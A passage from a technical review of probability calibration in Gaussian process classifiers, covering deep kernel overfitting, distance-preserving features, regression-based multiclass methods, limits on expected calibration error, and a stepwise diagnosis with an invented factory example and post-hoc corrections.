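and the first term still penalises a kernel that fits the data badly. They add that the original argument would apply equally to an ordinary squared-exponential kernel, which could shrink |M| with a very long length-scale. In practice, such fits don't end up as nearly straight lines.

The reply's algebra is right, but it doesn't show that a deep kernel is safe. A network can improve both terms at once by giving similar features to cases with similar values, just as it separated the coin tosses by class. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) also argues that a deep kernel can overfit while its determinant suggests a simple model.

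Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to performance on new data. They recommend, as one alternative, maximising the probability of some training labels given the rest, which they report improves deep kernels, especially on small data sets. This would not prevent the coin-toss failure, because the network has already used the labels being predicted to form the groups. Given half of the labels in each group, the log probability of the other half is still as high as −1.3.

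### Over-confidence on image data

In 2018, Tran and colleagues compared three combinations of convolutional methods and Gaussian processes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Reliability diagrams showed that stochastic variational deep kernel learning (SVDKL) and a convolutional Gaussian process with no network were over-confident, while the third method, GPDNN, was under-confident. Since SVDKL and GPDNN used the same network architecture, the direction of the error must depend partly on how the Gaussian process is attached and trained.

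Ober and colleagues later tested SVDKL on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with an 18-layer residual network. They either trained the whole model from scratch or trained an ordinary network first and then put a Gaussian process on its features. In the second case, they either froze the network or fine-tuned everything with the variational bound. The last column gives the geometric mean probability of the true class on misclassified images, calculated from their log likelihoods.

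| Model | Batch size | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | True class's probability when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100 | 79% | 0.18 | 2.05 | 0.0001 |
| SVDKL from scratch | 100 | 63% | 0.10 | 1.37 | 0.034 |
| Frozen features | 100 | 78% | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned | 100 | 79% | 0.15 | 1.13 | 0.005 |
| Frozen features | 500 | 79% | 0.13 | 1.07 | 0.009 |
| Fine-tuned | 500 | 79% | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.001 |

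The Gaussian process improved the network's probabilities but left them over-confident. In the fine-tuned model with a batch size of 100, misclassified images account for nearly all of the log loss. Correctly classified images must then have had a geometric mean probability of about 0.96, which is far too high for a classifier that is wrong on 21% of cases. Training from scratch gave the lowest ECE but much lower accuracy, and the ECE varied a lot between runs.

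With the larger batches, fine-tuning raised the bound per training image from −0.02 to almost zero, but the log loss on test images was much worse than with frozen features. Ober and colleagues attribute much of the practical success of deep kernels to the random noise of small batches, which limits how far the network can overfit the bound. Wilson and colleagues disagree, citing good results from training on the full data set at every step.

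### Features that preserve distance

One remedy for feature collapse is to stop the network from shrinking distances too much. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, h(x) = x + r(x). If r never increases a distance by more than a factor α below 1, then

(1 − α)|x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (1 + α)|x − x′|.

Spectral normalisation keeps α small by estimating each weight matrix's largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, and scaling the matrix down if that value exceeds a set limit. SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), applies this step after every training update and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. DUE, from van Amersfoort and colleagues, combines the same constraint with a sparse variational Gaussian process. *A Simple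 Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that a classifier's uncertainty should reflect an input's distance from both the decision boundary and the training data.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the lower bound is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so two inputs 100 length-scales apart could end up only 0.1 length-scales apart. Real networks may stay well above this bound, but the constraint alone doesn't guarantee cautious predictions. Distance between raw images is also a crude measure of how unfamiliar a picture is. Ober and colleagues note that these methods still need settings tuned on validation data.

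SNGP's output layer uses random features φ(x) = cos(Wh(x) + b), where W and b are fixed random numbers. As Mucsányi and colleagues write it, the latent variance is

φ(x)ᵀ(ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹φ(x),

where Ψ contains the features of the training cases. Every class has this same variance. In their 2025 tests, one version used an exponential link and a closed-form prediction, and SNGP had an ECE of 0.041 on CIFAR-10 and 0.058 on ImageNet. But in that formula the variance multiplies every class's term by e^(σ\*²/2), which cancels when one divides by the sum. These two figures therefore measure the calibration of the latent means alone and are no evidence about the benefit of the variance.

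The variance does affect predictions with the other links. On CIFAR-100, the comparison with a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a network was:

| Link | SNGP log loss | SNGP accuracy | Last-layer Laplace log loss | Last-layer Laplace accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.972 | 77.8% | 0.922 | 78.2% |
| Φ, normalised | 0.900 | 79.0% | 0.888 | 78.9% |
| Logistic, normalised | 1.000 | 78.4% | 0.942 | 78.1% |

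Laplace had the lower log loss in every row, so SNGP had no advantage on familiar images here. Changing SNGP's link from the softmax to Φ lowered its log loss more than switching to Laplace did, though the change also altered the training loss and raised accuracy. Distance preservation should matter more for unfamiliar inputs, but the results there were mixed. SNGP with the logistic link was best at telling corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones, but it wasn't among the three best methods for mildly corrupted ImageNet images.

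### Averaging over networks

A Bayesian treatment of the weights addresses overfitting more directly, because it averages over many networks that fit the training labels. An ensemble of separately trained networks is a cruder way to do the same. In the coin-toss example, if five networks memorise the labels but assign new cases to the two groups independently, averaging their probabilities lowers the expected log loss from 1.99 to 0.85. The loss falls because the networks often disagree, so it would fall less if they shared mistakes.

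On their one-input problem, Ober and colleagues sampled the network's weights by MCMC, and the overfitting disappeared. On CIFAR-10 they used a sampler that needs less computation and adds noise to each training step. With it, SVDKL had an ECE of 0.13 and a log loss of 1.11. Frozen features had performed about as well while using far less memory and computation at test time.

Tran and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeatedly switches off a random half of the units and averages the predictions. For the Gaussian process, they used the arc-cosine kernel, which is the covariance of an infinitely wide layer of rectified linear units, and approximated it with a finite number of random units. The ECE was 0.012 with a shallow network on CIFAR-10 and about 0.05 with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Dropout without a Gaussian process did about as well, so most of the improvement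 probably came from the averaging.

The kernel itself offers little protection far from the data. For feature vectors **a** and **b** at an angle θ, and leaving out separate length-scales, it is

(σ²/π) |**a**| |**b**| [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

With one positive label and a prior variance of 1 at the labelled features, the predicted probability at ten times those features is 0.748, the same as for a linear kernel. In the opposite direction, it is 0.5.

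Dropout also failed badly in one case, when Tran and colleagues added it to GPDNN on CIFAR-100. The error rate was 82% and the ECE was 0.527. Most of that ECE must come from over-confidence, because confidence cannot fall more than 0.18 below an accuracy of 18%. The log loss was 8.6, compared with 4.6 for a forecast that gives all 100 classes equal probability.

### A feature map that is partly too cautious

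*Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (May 2026) uses the inner product of the network's features as the kernel, k(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′), with no outer kernel. For tabular data, the network has two hidden layers and 64 outputs. The method fits the network by marginal likelihood on four subsets of at most 20,000 cases each, then computes the posterior from all the training data. The subsets have to be larger than for ordinary kernels, partly to avoid overfitting. For classification, the method converts the labels to regression targets and fits a temperature on held-out cases.

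The paper reports ECE only after temperature scaling, so its results don't show how well calibrated the learned kernel was beforehand. The over-confident part of the remaining ECE can't exceed the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1. On the MNIST digits, the error rate was 0.8% and the ECE 0.045, so at least 0.037 of the ECE was under-confidence. The same calculation gives at least 0.024 out of 0.044 on HTRU2, a set of pulsar candidates, and at least 0.021 out of 0.048 on Letter, a set of printed letters.

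This caution more likely comes from converting the labels and using one temperature for all cases than from latent variance, which is too small to explain it. With 64 features and n training cases, the latent variance at the training inputs averages at most 64/n of the noise variance, if all labels have equal noise. For Letter, with 15,000 training cases, that limit is 0.4%. Using one temperature can cause caution because a few confident mistakes can raise the fitted value, which makes predictions for the many easy cases too cautious.

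### When learned features help

In some of the 2026 results, learned features improved both accuracy and calibration. On MiniBooNE, a set of particle-physics measurements, the feature map had an error rate of 6.1% and an ECE of 0.031, compared with 6.4% and 0.041 for a sparse variational Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel. On a set of brain recordings, the feature map had an error rate of 3.7% and an ECE of 0.045, compared with 4.2% and 0.068 for a Gaussian process that uses only each case's 400 nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour method was better on both measures on SUSY, which has four million training cases.

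Over-confidence seems to depend largely on whether the features separate new cases as cleanly as they do the training cases. In the CIFAR-10 table, the network had classified every training image correctly before the Gaussian process was fitted to its features. The Gaussian process was therefore fitted to almost perfectly separated groups, which gave no indication that a fifth of new images would fall in the wrong group.

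When Ober and colleagues added randomly cropped and flipped copies of the training images, test accuracy rose to 86% and the network's ECE fell to 0.09. A Gaussian process on the frozen features had the same ECE and lowered the log loss only from 0.70 to 0.68. Fine-tuning with a batch size of 100 lowered the log loss to 0.64, but a batch size of 500 raised it to 0.84. Freezing the features is therefore safer, and it also makes it practical to refit the amplitude on labelled cases that the network has never seen.

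## How well calibrated are Gaussian process classifiers in measured comparisons?

Two Gaussian process classifiers with the same kind of kernel and nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification* (Williams, Tetali and colleagues, 2026) compares five types of classifier, all with a squared-exponential kernel, on ten public data sets. On the three-class Wine data set, one classifier had an accuracy of 98% and an ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.07, while another had an accuracy of 97% and an ECE of 0.55.

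### Five classifiers on ten data sets

Their own method turns classification into regression. It replaces each label with a probability vector that gives the labelled class a weight λ and spreads the remaining 1 − λ equally over all K classes. It then converts the logarithms of these probabilities into K − 1 log-ratios, which can take any real value, and fits them by ordinary Gaussian process regression, whose posterior has an exact formula. A softmax converts the predictions back into probabilities. With two classes, the single log-ratio is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) up to a constant factor, and the labels become targets of ±ln((1 + λ)/(1 − λ)). At λ = 0.99 these are ±5.3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.995 and 0.005.

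The Dirichlet-based classifier also turns labels into regression targets. The logistic-softmax and bijective-softmax classifiers keep the labels and add hidden variables that simplify inference, as in Pólya-Gamma augmentation. The fifth is the sparse variational classifier. Each cell of the table gives the log loss and then the ECE, averaged over five random splits.

| Data set (classes) | Log-ratio | Dirichlet | Logistic-softmax | Bijective-softmax | Sparse variational |
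|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (3) | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.36 | 0.87 / 0.55 | – |
| Glass (6) | 0.82 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.13 | 1.24 / 0.26 | 1.53 / 0.42 | – |
| Thyroid (3) | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.06 | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.83 / 0.39 | – |
| EEG (2) | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.28 / 0.03 | 0.60 / 0.07 | 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.40 / 0.04 |
| HTRU2 (2) | 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
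| Magic (2) | 0.32 / 0.02 | 0.33 / 0.03 | 0.43 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.03 |
| MiniBooNE (2) | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.07 | 0.26 / 0.08 | 0.23 / 0.03 |
| Drive (11) | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.54 / 0.32 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| Letter (26) | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.04 | 1.47 / 0.48 | 0.91 / 0.28 | 0.13 / 0.04 |
| MoCap (5) | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.58 / 0.22 | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.04 |

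The first three data sets have 178 to 215 cases, so inference without inducing inputs was practical. The other seven have 10,980 to 120,064 training cases, and every method used 200 to 500 inducing inputs on them.

The large gaps all involve the two softmax variants with hidden variables, which are too cautious. On Wine, the bijective-softmax classifier was wrong on 3% of cases, so over-confidence can account for at most 0.03 of its ECE of 0.55. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the true class was 0.42, not far above the 0.33 of a forecast that ignores the inputs.

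The inference method can't easily explain this caution, because on the small data sets both classifiers sampled from the posterior. The link function is a plausible cause for the logistic-softmax. It divides the logistic function of each latent value by the sum over all classes, and the logistic function never exceeds 1. If the other latent values stay at 0, even an infinite latent value for one class gives it a probability of only 0.5 with three classes and 0.07 with 26. A confident prediction therefore requires latent values well below zero for every other class. An ordinary softmax has no such limit. Williams and colleagues also ran these two classifiers in different software from the rest, so differences in fitting may have contributed.

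They conclude that sparse variational classifiers can also lag behind the two regression-based methods. The ECE results give this little support, since the sparse variational classifier's ECE is within 0.01 of the log-ratio method's on every data set. Its log loss is clearly worse on EEG and MoCap, but so is its accuracy (81% against 89% on EEG), and on Letter its log loss is lower.

### Labels as regression targets

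The simplest way to use regression for classification is to code the labels as 0 and 1 and fit them directly. In *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018) note that with unlimited data, the function with the lowest squared error is the true class probability. With limited data, their reliability diagrams for this method were S-shaped, which means the predicted probabilities were too close to 0.5.

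The regression model is poorly calibrated partly because it assumes the same noise everywhere. A 0/1 label has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 where p = 0.5 but only 0.01 where p = 0.99. A single fitted noise variance lies between these, so the model gives labels too little weight where the classes are cleanly separated and pulls its predictions there towards the prior mean. Its predictions can also fall below 0 or above 1. Milios and colleagues removed the S shape by fitting a logistic curve to the outputs on held-out cases, but they had to reserve 20% of the training data for this.

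Their Dirichlet-based method changes the targets instead. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors, with one positive parameter for each class. For each training case, the method sets this parameter to 1 + α for the labelled class and α for every other class, where α is a small smoothing parameter. One can generate a Dirichlet vector by drawing an independent gamma variable for each class and dividing by their sum. The method treats the logarithm of each gamma variable as Gaussian, choosing its mean and variance so that the variable itself keeps the right mean and variance. For a parameter a, this gives

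target = ln a − v/2, noise variance v = ln(1 + 1/a).

At α = 0.01, the labelled class gets a target of −0.33 with noise variance 0.69, and every other class gets −6.9 with noise variance 4.6. The method then fits one Gaussian process regression per class and applies a softmax to the latent values.

The marginal likelihood doesn't help choose α, because a larger α brings the targets closer together, which makes them easier to fit with a zero-mean prior. Milios and colleagues chose the value with the lowest log loss on the training data. Williams and colleagues used a validation set to choose both α and λ.

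The table shows how much this choice affects the predicted probability of the positive class in a two-class problem. The values are calculated for an input with so many labels that the prior no longer matters there. Each latent value then settles at the average of its targets, weighted by the inverse of their noise variances.

| Share of positive labels | Log-ratio, λ = 0.9 | Log-ratio, λ = 0.99 | Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | Dirichlet, α = 0.01 |
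|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.643 | 0.742 | 0.609 | 0.647 |
| 80% | 0.854 | 0.960 | 0.816 | 0.902 |
| 95% | 0.934 | 0.992 | 0.937 | 0.992 |
| 99% | 0.947 | 0.994 | 0.959 | 0.998 |

Collecting more labels does not correct these errors. With λ = 0.99, the log-ratio method gives 0.960 at an input where 80% of the labels are positive, no matter how many labels there are. With λ = 0.9, it is less over-confident there but can never give a probability above 0.95, so it is too cautious where almost all the labels agree. Neither method has a setting that is right for every frequency of positive labels. A probit or logistic model does not have this problem at a single input, because its likelihood is the actual probability of the labels.

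The values that Williams and colleagues selected by validation fit this calculation. On Magic, where both methods misclassified 13% of cases, they chose λ = 0.95 and α = 0.1. On Drive, where the error rate was about 1%, they chose λ = 0.999999 and α = 0.0001. In a simulation with three overlapping classes, λ = 0.9 gave the most stable calibration, and larger values made the classifier over-confident for ambiguous inputs. Validation therefore finds a compromise for a whole data set, which may still leave the classifier over-confident where the labels are noisy and too cautious where they are clean.

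In 2018, Milios and colleagues tested their Dirichlet-based classifier on nine data sets with 10,980 to 4 million training cases. Its reliability diagrams and those of the sparse variational classifier both lay close to the diagonal, and the two were also similarly calibrated in the 2026 comparison. Milios and colleagues reported that their classifier needed only a fraction of the sparse variational classifier's training time, but in the 2026 comparison it took 4,443 seconds on the Letter data set, against 697 for the sparse variational classifier.

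### What more than two classes add

With K classes, an uninformative prediction gives each class a probability of 1/K, so a cautious classifier's predictions cluster near 0.1 when there are ten classes, rather than near 0.5 as with two. The usual softmax model has one more latent function than it needs, because adding the same number to all K latent values leaves the probabilities unchanged. The log-ratio and bijective-softmax models use K − 1 latent functions.

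Another approach is to train K two-class models, each separating one class from all the others, and to divide each model's probability by the sum of all K. Scikit-learn's classifier does this by default. Rescaling can magnify slight caution. Suppose the model for the correct class gives 0.95 and every other model gives 0.05, although the case clearly belongs to that class. The rescaled probability is 0.90 with three classes, 0.68 with ten and 0.43 with 26. Each model is off by only 0.05, but the errors of the other models add up in the denominator.

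The Dirichlet-based method can compute its probabilities from the latent values or from simulated targets, which include the label noise. On an easy problem with well-separated classes, Williams and colleagues found no errors with a single sample of the latent values, but a 7.6% error rate with a single sample of the noisy targets. The problem grows with the number of classes, because noise becomes more likely to give a wrong class the largest value. Averaging over many samples reduces it.

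In another simulation, the number of classes rose from 2 to 256 while the number of training cases stayed at 1,000. The log-ratio method was better calibrated than the Dirichlet-based one with 4 to 32 classes but worse with more than 64. The sparse variational classifier was the more accurate choice with more than 64 classes, when there were fewer than 16 training cases per class.

The ECE becomes less informative with more classes, because the usual version uses only the probability of the most probable class. If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, its ECE is zero. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) discusses responses to the drawbacks of ECE, including multi-class and class-wise calibration, which take the other probabilities into account.

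### ECE values that the log loss rules out

The log loss puts an upper limit on the ECE. Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to the true class of a case. If its prediction is right, its confidence is p, which falls short of certainty by 1 − p. If its prediction is wrong, its confidence in the wrong class is at most 1 − p. The gap between confidence and outcome is therefore never more than 1 − p, and averaging within bins can only make gaps smaller. Since the average of p is at least its geometric mean,

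ECE ≤ 1 − e^(−log loss).

Some of the published ECE values for Drive and Wine exceed this limit. On Drive, the log-ratio and Dirichlet-based classifiers have a log loss of 0.02, so their ECE can't exceed 0.025 even after allowing for rounding, but the reported value is 0.05. The sparse variational classifier has a log loss of 0.03, so its ECE can be at most 0.034, but the reported value is also 0.05. On Wine, ECE can be at most 0.063 for a log loss of 0.06, but the reported value is 0.07.

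A likely explanation is that the code compared the accuracy in each bin with the bin's midpoint instead of the mean confidence, which the paper's formula requires. With ten equal bins, the top bin has a midpoint of 0.95, so a classifier that is almost always certain and right would get an ECE of about 0.05. This would also explain why the ECE on Drive varied by less than 0.001 between splits for both regression-based methods. If so, the small ECEs in the comparison are weak evidence of which classifier is better calibrated. On MoCap, for example, the sparse variational classifier has a slightly lower ECE than the log-ratio method, although its log loss is twice as high. The main finding still holds, because using midpoints can change the ECE by at most 0.05, too little to account for values of 0.3 or 0.5.

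The signs of caution in *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* may have a similar cause. Its classifier had an ECE of 0.045 on MNIST, but using midpoints would give an ECE of about 0.04 even for a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same error rate. The paper gives error rates and ECEs but no log losses, so the limit can't be used to check this.

### How large a test set the ECE needs

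On small test sets, sampling noise alone can produce an ECE as large as many of those in the table. For example, if a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidences were spread evenly over five bins centred at 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, its ECE would average about 0.10 on 50 test cases, 0.07 on 100, 0.02 on 1,000 and 0.01 on 5,000.

Williams and colleagues tested on 50 cases per split for the three small data sets. On Glass, the two regression-based methods were right about 70% of the time and had an ECE of 0.13. At that accuracy, with so few cases, most of the ECE could be noise. Averaging over five splits makes the result more stable but doesn't remove ECE's upward bias. Williams and colleagues also chose the smoothing parameter for these data sets partly by the ECE on validation sets of only 13 to 17 cases.

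The test sets for the seven larger data sets had 4,000 to 10,000 cases, so noise matters much less, though it is still of the same order as the 0.01 differences between the best methods. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* used 1,000 test cases per run and five runs. The feature map's 0.01 advantage in ECE on MiniBooNE is smaller than the bias that noise could produce in either value. Even with a large test set, some bins may be nearly empty. Milios and colleagues note that very few cases fall in the middle of the HTRU2 diagram, and they plot the number of cases in each bin beside the curves.

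### Comparisons with neural networks and support vector machines

Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, compared scikit-learn's Gaussian process classifier with a support vector machine and neural networks. Each model predicted whether a column would buckle under compression, given the stiffness of its material at 16 positions. Stiffness took two possible values in the first version of the data, three in the second and any value between 1 and 8 in the third. The Gaussian process had a squared-exponential kernel, and the support vector machine had a logistic correction fitted by cross-validation.

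Single neural networks varied widely in ECE and tended to be worse calibrated than the Gaussian process and the support vector machine. An average of ten networks did about as well as those two. As the training set grew from 200 to 10,000 cases, the Gaussian process's error and ECE both fell, and the correlations between them were 0.69, 0.97 and 0.995 on the three versions. The correlation across all the models was only 0.52, so a low error rate is a poor guide to which kind of model is well calibrated.

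The labels came from computer simulations and so contained practically no noise. With such labels, scikit-learn's Laplace approximation should be too cautious if the amplitude is large, but the paper doesn't give the fitted amplitude. If the kernel was scikit-learn's squared-exponential kernel alone, with no constant factor, the amplitude stayed at 1, and the prior itself would have made the predictions more cautious. The ECE can't confirm either effect because it doesn't distinguish excess caution from overconfidence. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues recommend looking at the reliability diagram as well, partly for this reason. The result is therefore good evidence that an ordinary Gaussian process classifier can compete with an ensemble of networks on these data, but not that its inference is accurate.

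A small example in *Calibrated simplex-mapping classification* (Heese, Schmid and colleagues, 2023) points more directly to caution. It compared two classifiers trained on 25 noise-free cases with one input. One was a Gaussian process classifier with a squared-exponential kernel and EP. The other was a Gaussian process regression whose target was each case's distance from the nearest case of the opposite class, made positive or negative according to class. The Gaussian process classifier predicted the classes accurately but was much less confident than the regression, even close to the training cases.

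EP is usually close to the exact posterior, so the kernel, its parameters and the logistic link are more likely causes than the inference. The two classifiers also define probability differently. The regression-based one uses the probability that the latent value is positive, Φ(μ\*/σ\*), which does not allow for label noise. With a latent mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, it gives 0.99997, while a probit classifier with the same latent distribution gives 0.83. The higher value suits noise-free labels but would be badly over-confident if one label in ten were wrong. The later comparison by Williams and colleagues covers much larger and noisier data, but it uses fixed targets for each class instead of distances.

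### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

Most of these comparisons can't show why one classifier is better calibrated than another, because they changed more than one thing at once. Williams and colleagues kept the form of the kernel fixed but changed the likelihood and the inference, and each method fitted its own kernel parameters. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* changed both the kernel and the approximation. Heese and colleagues changed the kernel, the targets and the link.

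Tatzel and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the inference method by giving every method the same kernel and fixed parameters, with a softmax link. On 100,000 simulated training cases in ten classes, they compared their iterative Laplace method with Laplace inference on subsets of up to 2,000 cases and with sparse variational inference using up to 10,000 inducing inputs. Their method had the best accuracy, log loss and ECE, averaged over five runs. This suggests that using all the data can matter more for calibration than the error of the Laplace approximation, at least when the data are plentiful and the kernel is given.

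On 20,000 MNIST digits, Tatzel and colleagues' method again had better accuracy and log loss than sparse variational inference but a slightly worse ECE. They explain that a classifier can have a lower ECE at the expense of accuracy, as a random forecast does. That is possible, but Laplace inference is cautious on clean labels, and stopping the solver early makes it more cautious, which would also explain the result. A signed calibration error would help to distinguish the two explanations.

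A small experiment can leave it unclear which inference method is better calibrated, even when only the inference changes. *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares two variational methods for deep Gaussian processes, in which the output of one Gaussian process is the input of the next. Both methods classified images using features from a pretrained network. The standard method had an ECE of 0.073 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.095 on CIFAR-10 and 0.294 on CIFAR-100. The new method was better in four of six comparisons of ECE and Brier score. But the experiment used a single random seed and estimated each probability from 16 samples, so the smaller differences might not recur in a second run.

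## How can one find the cause of badly calibrated outputs and correct it?

One can find the cause of bad calibration by changing the kernel, its fitted parameters and the inference method one at a time. One can't identify the cause from the probabilities alone, because all three can push them in the same direction.

### Five steps

1. Find out whether the probabilities are wrong at all. Sort labelled cases that played no part in training into bins of similar confidence, and subtract the accuracy in each bin from the mean confidence. A negative gap means the classifier is too cautious. If cases with a confidence of 0.55 are right 55% of the time, there is nothing to correct.
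2. For the cases with the largest gaps, look at μ\*, σ\*² and the prior correlations with the nearest training cases. With a squared-exponential kernel, a correlation below 0.1 means that the two inputs are more than 2.1 length-scales apart.
3. Keep the kernel parameters fixed and replace Laplace with EP or MCMC. Any change in the probabilities then comes from the approximation.
4. Keep the inference method fixed and change the kernel, with the prior variance matched so that a larger amplitude doesn't pass for a better shape.
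5. Refit the parameters with the chosen kernel and inference method, then repeat the first step on labelled cases that none of these steps has used.

Refitting the kernel parameters comes last because it changes the amplitude and length-scale together, and because each inference method's estimate of the marginal likelihood favours parameters that suit that method.

The first step is to check whether the predicted probabilities are too cautious or too confident overall, which a single number can summarise. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace one such test to Cox in 1958. It raises each class probability to a power β, rescales the results to sum to 1, and finds the β that best fits held-out labels. A β above 1 means the original probabilities were too cautious overall, and a β below 1 means they were too confident. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric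 Calibration for Classification*, instead measure the average confidence on wrong predictions and the average doubt on correct ones. Weighting the first by the error rate and the second by the accuracy, then subtracting, gives the mean confidence minus the accuracy. They prove that the absolute value of this difference can't exceed the expected calibration error (ECE).

Opposite errors can cancel in either summary, so the first step uses bins. Errors can also cancel within a bin if the classifier is too cautious in one region of the input space and too confident in another. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) addresses this with a method that learns signed calibration error as a function of the input.

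| Symptom on held-out cases | Test | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and accuracy both near 0.5 | Signed gap is close to zero | Noisy labels or overlapping classes | None needed for the probabilities; better inputs may help |
| Too cautious; σ\*² close to σ_f², low correlation with every training case | Change the kernel at matched variance | Short length-scale, irrelevant inputs or no data nearby | Separate length-scales, an additive kernel or more labels |
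| Too cautious; μ\* well away from 0, training cases nearby | Replace Laplace with EP or MCMC | Laplace approximation | EP or MCMC, then refit |
| Too cautious; σ_f of 1 or less, inference method hardly matters | Raise σ_f alone | Amplitude fixed or fitted too low | Fit the amplitude |
| Over-confident near the data; σ\*² very small | Replace variational inference with EP or MCMC | Variational posterior too narrow | EP or MCMC, then refit |
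| Over-confident; few labels, very large σ_f | Compare several amplitudes | Amplitude fitted to too little evidence | Average over kernel parameters |
| Over-confident far from the data | Remove linear or polynomial terms at matched variance | Extrapolated trend | A kernel whose correlations fade with distance |
| Over-confident with neural-network features | Refit on cases the network has not seen | Features separate the training cases too cleanly | Freeze the network and refit the amplitude on unseen cases |

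### A constructed case

This example is invented, but its predicted probabilities come from the one-label formulas used throughout. A factory classifies parts as sound or faulty from several measurements, only one of which matters. Its classifier uses the Laplace approximation and a squared-exponential kernel with σ_f = 20 and one length-scale for all measurements. For simplicity, only the nearest labelled part affects each prediction.

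The factory holds out 400 labelled parts. Half are familiar, with nearly the same measurements as a part in the training set. The other half are isolated, three length-scales from the nearest training part. The classifier is right on 97% of the familiar parts with a mean confidence of 0.66, and on 85% of the isolated parts with a mean confidence of 0.50. Mean confidence minus accuracy is −0.31 for the familiar parts and −0.35 for the isolated ones. Both gaps are more than ten times their sampling errors, so the classifier is much too cautious on both groups.

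The errors probably have different causes. For a familiar part predicted to be sound, the latent mean μ\* is 2.84 and the latent variance σ\*² is 44, far below the prior variance of 400. The training data are therefore informative about this part, and the approximation is the likely cause. For an isolated part, μ\* is only 0.03, σ\*² is practically 400 and the correlation with the nearest labelled part is 0.01, so the kernel is the likely cause.

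The table shows the next two steps. The new kernel keeps σ_f at 20 but has much longer length-scales for the irrelevant measurements, so the isolated parts are now within half a length-scale of a labelled part.

| Inference | Familiar parts, either kernel | Isolated parts, old kernel | Isolated parts, new kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.664 | 0.501 | 0.589 |
| EP | 0.906 | 0.504 | 0.838 |
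| MCMC | 0.978 | 0.504 | 0.843 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Better inference corrects the probabilities for the familiar parts but doesn't improve those for the isolated parts, which also need the new kernel. Under Laplace, the new kernel raises the probability for the isolated parts only to 0.589, so someone who changed the kernel alone might wrongly conclude that the length-scale had little to do with the problem. Refitting may still change the amplitude, but this matters little here, because at σ_f = 30 the exact probabilities would be 0.985 and 0.843.

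### Correcting the finished probabilities

If better inference is too slow, or the probabilities are still miscalibrated after refitting, one can correct them without changing the classifier. The usual methods use labelled cases kept out of training, called a calibration set, to learn a map from the original probabilities to corrected ones. The log-odds of an original probability p are s = ln(p/(1 − p)).

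- **Platt scaling** fits a logistic curve with two parameters, q = 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))). Platt designed it to turn the scores of support vector machines into probabilities, with the raw score in place of s.
- **Temperature scaling** has one parameter, q = 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)). A temperature T below 1 moves probabilities away from 0.5, and one above 1 moves them towards it. With more than two classes, it divides every input to the softmax by T. This is the same correction as Cox's, with β = 1/T.
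- **Isotonic regression** assumes only that the map h never decreases, and minimises Σ (yᵢ − h(pᵢ))² with labels coded 0 and 1. The result is a step function.

The earlier forecaster gave probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 to groups with true frequencies of 0.80 and 0.20. The log-odds are ±0.62 and should be ±1.39, so a temperature of 0.45 corrects both groups. For isotonic regression, suppose that equally many cases have predictions of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58, with observed frequencies of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The first two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method maps the first two predictions to their average frequency, 0.55, and the third to 0.7.

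Temperature scaling is easy to fit. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss on the calibration set is a convex function of β, with a single minimum if the classifier makes at least one mistake on that set. At that minimum, the average log loss equals the loss expected if the corrected probabilities were right. Isotonic regression is more flexible, so it needs more data. To avoid overfitting when data are scarce, *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) combines it with cross-fitting, which rotates the calibration cases through several splits.

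With a Gaussian process classifier, it matters whether the temperature acts before or after the averaging over the latent value. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* divides the latent values by T before averaging. With a probit link, this turns the prediction into

Φ(μ\* / √(T² + σ\*²)),

which hardly depends on T when the latent variance is large. For the familiar parts under Laplace, even a temperature of zero would raise the probability only from 0.664 to 0.666. A temperature applied to the finished probability can raise it as far as necessary.

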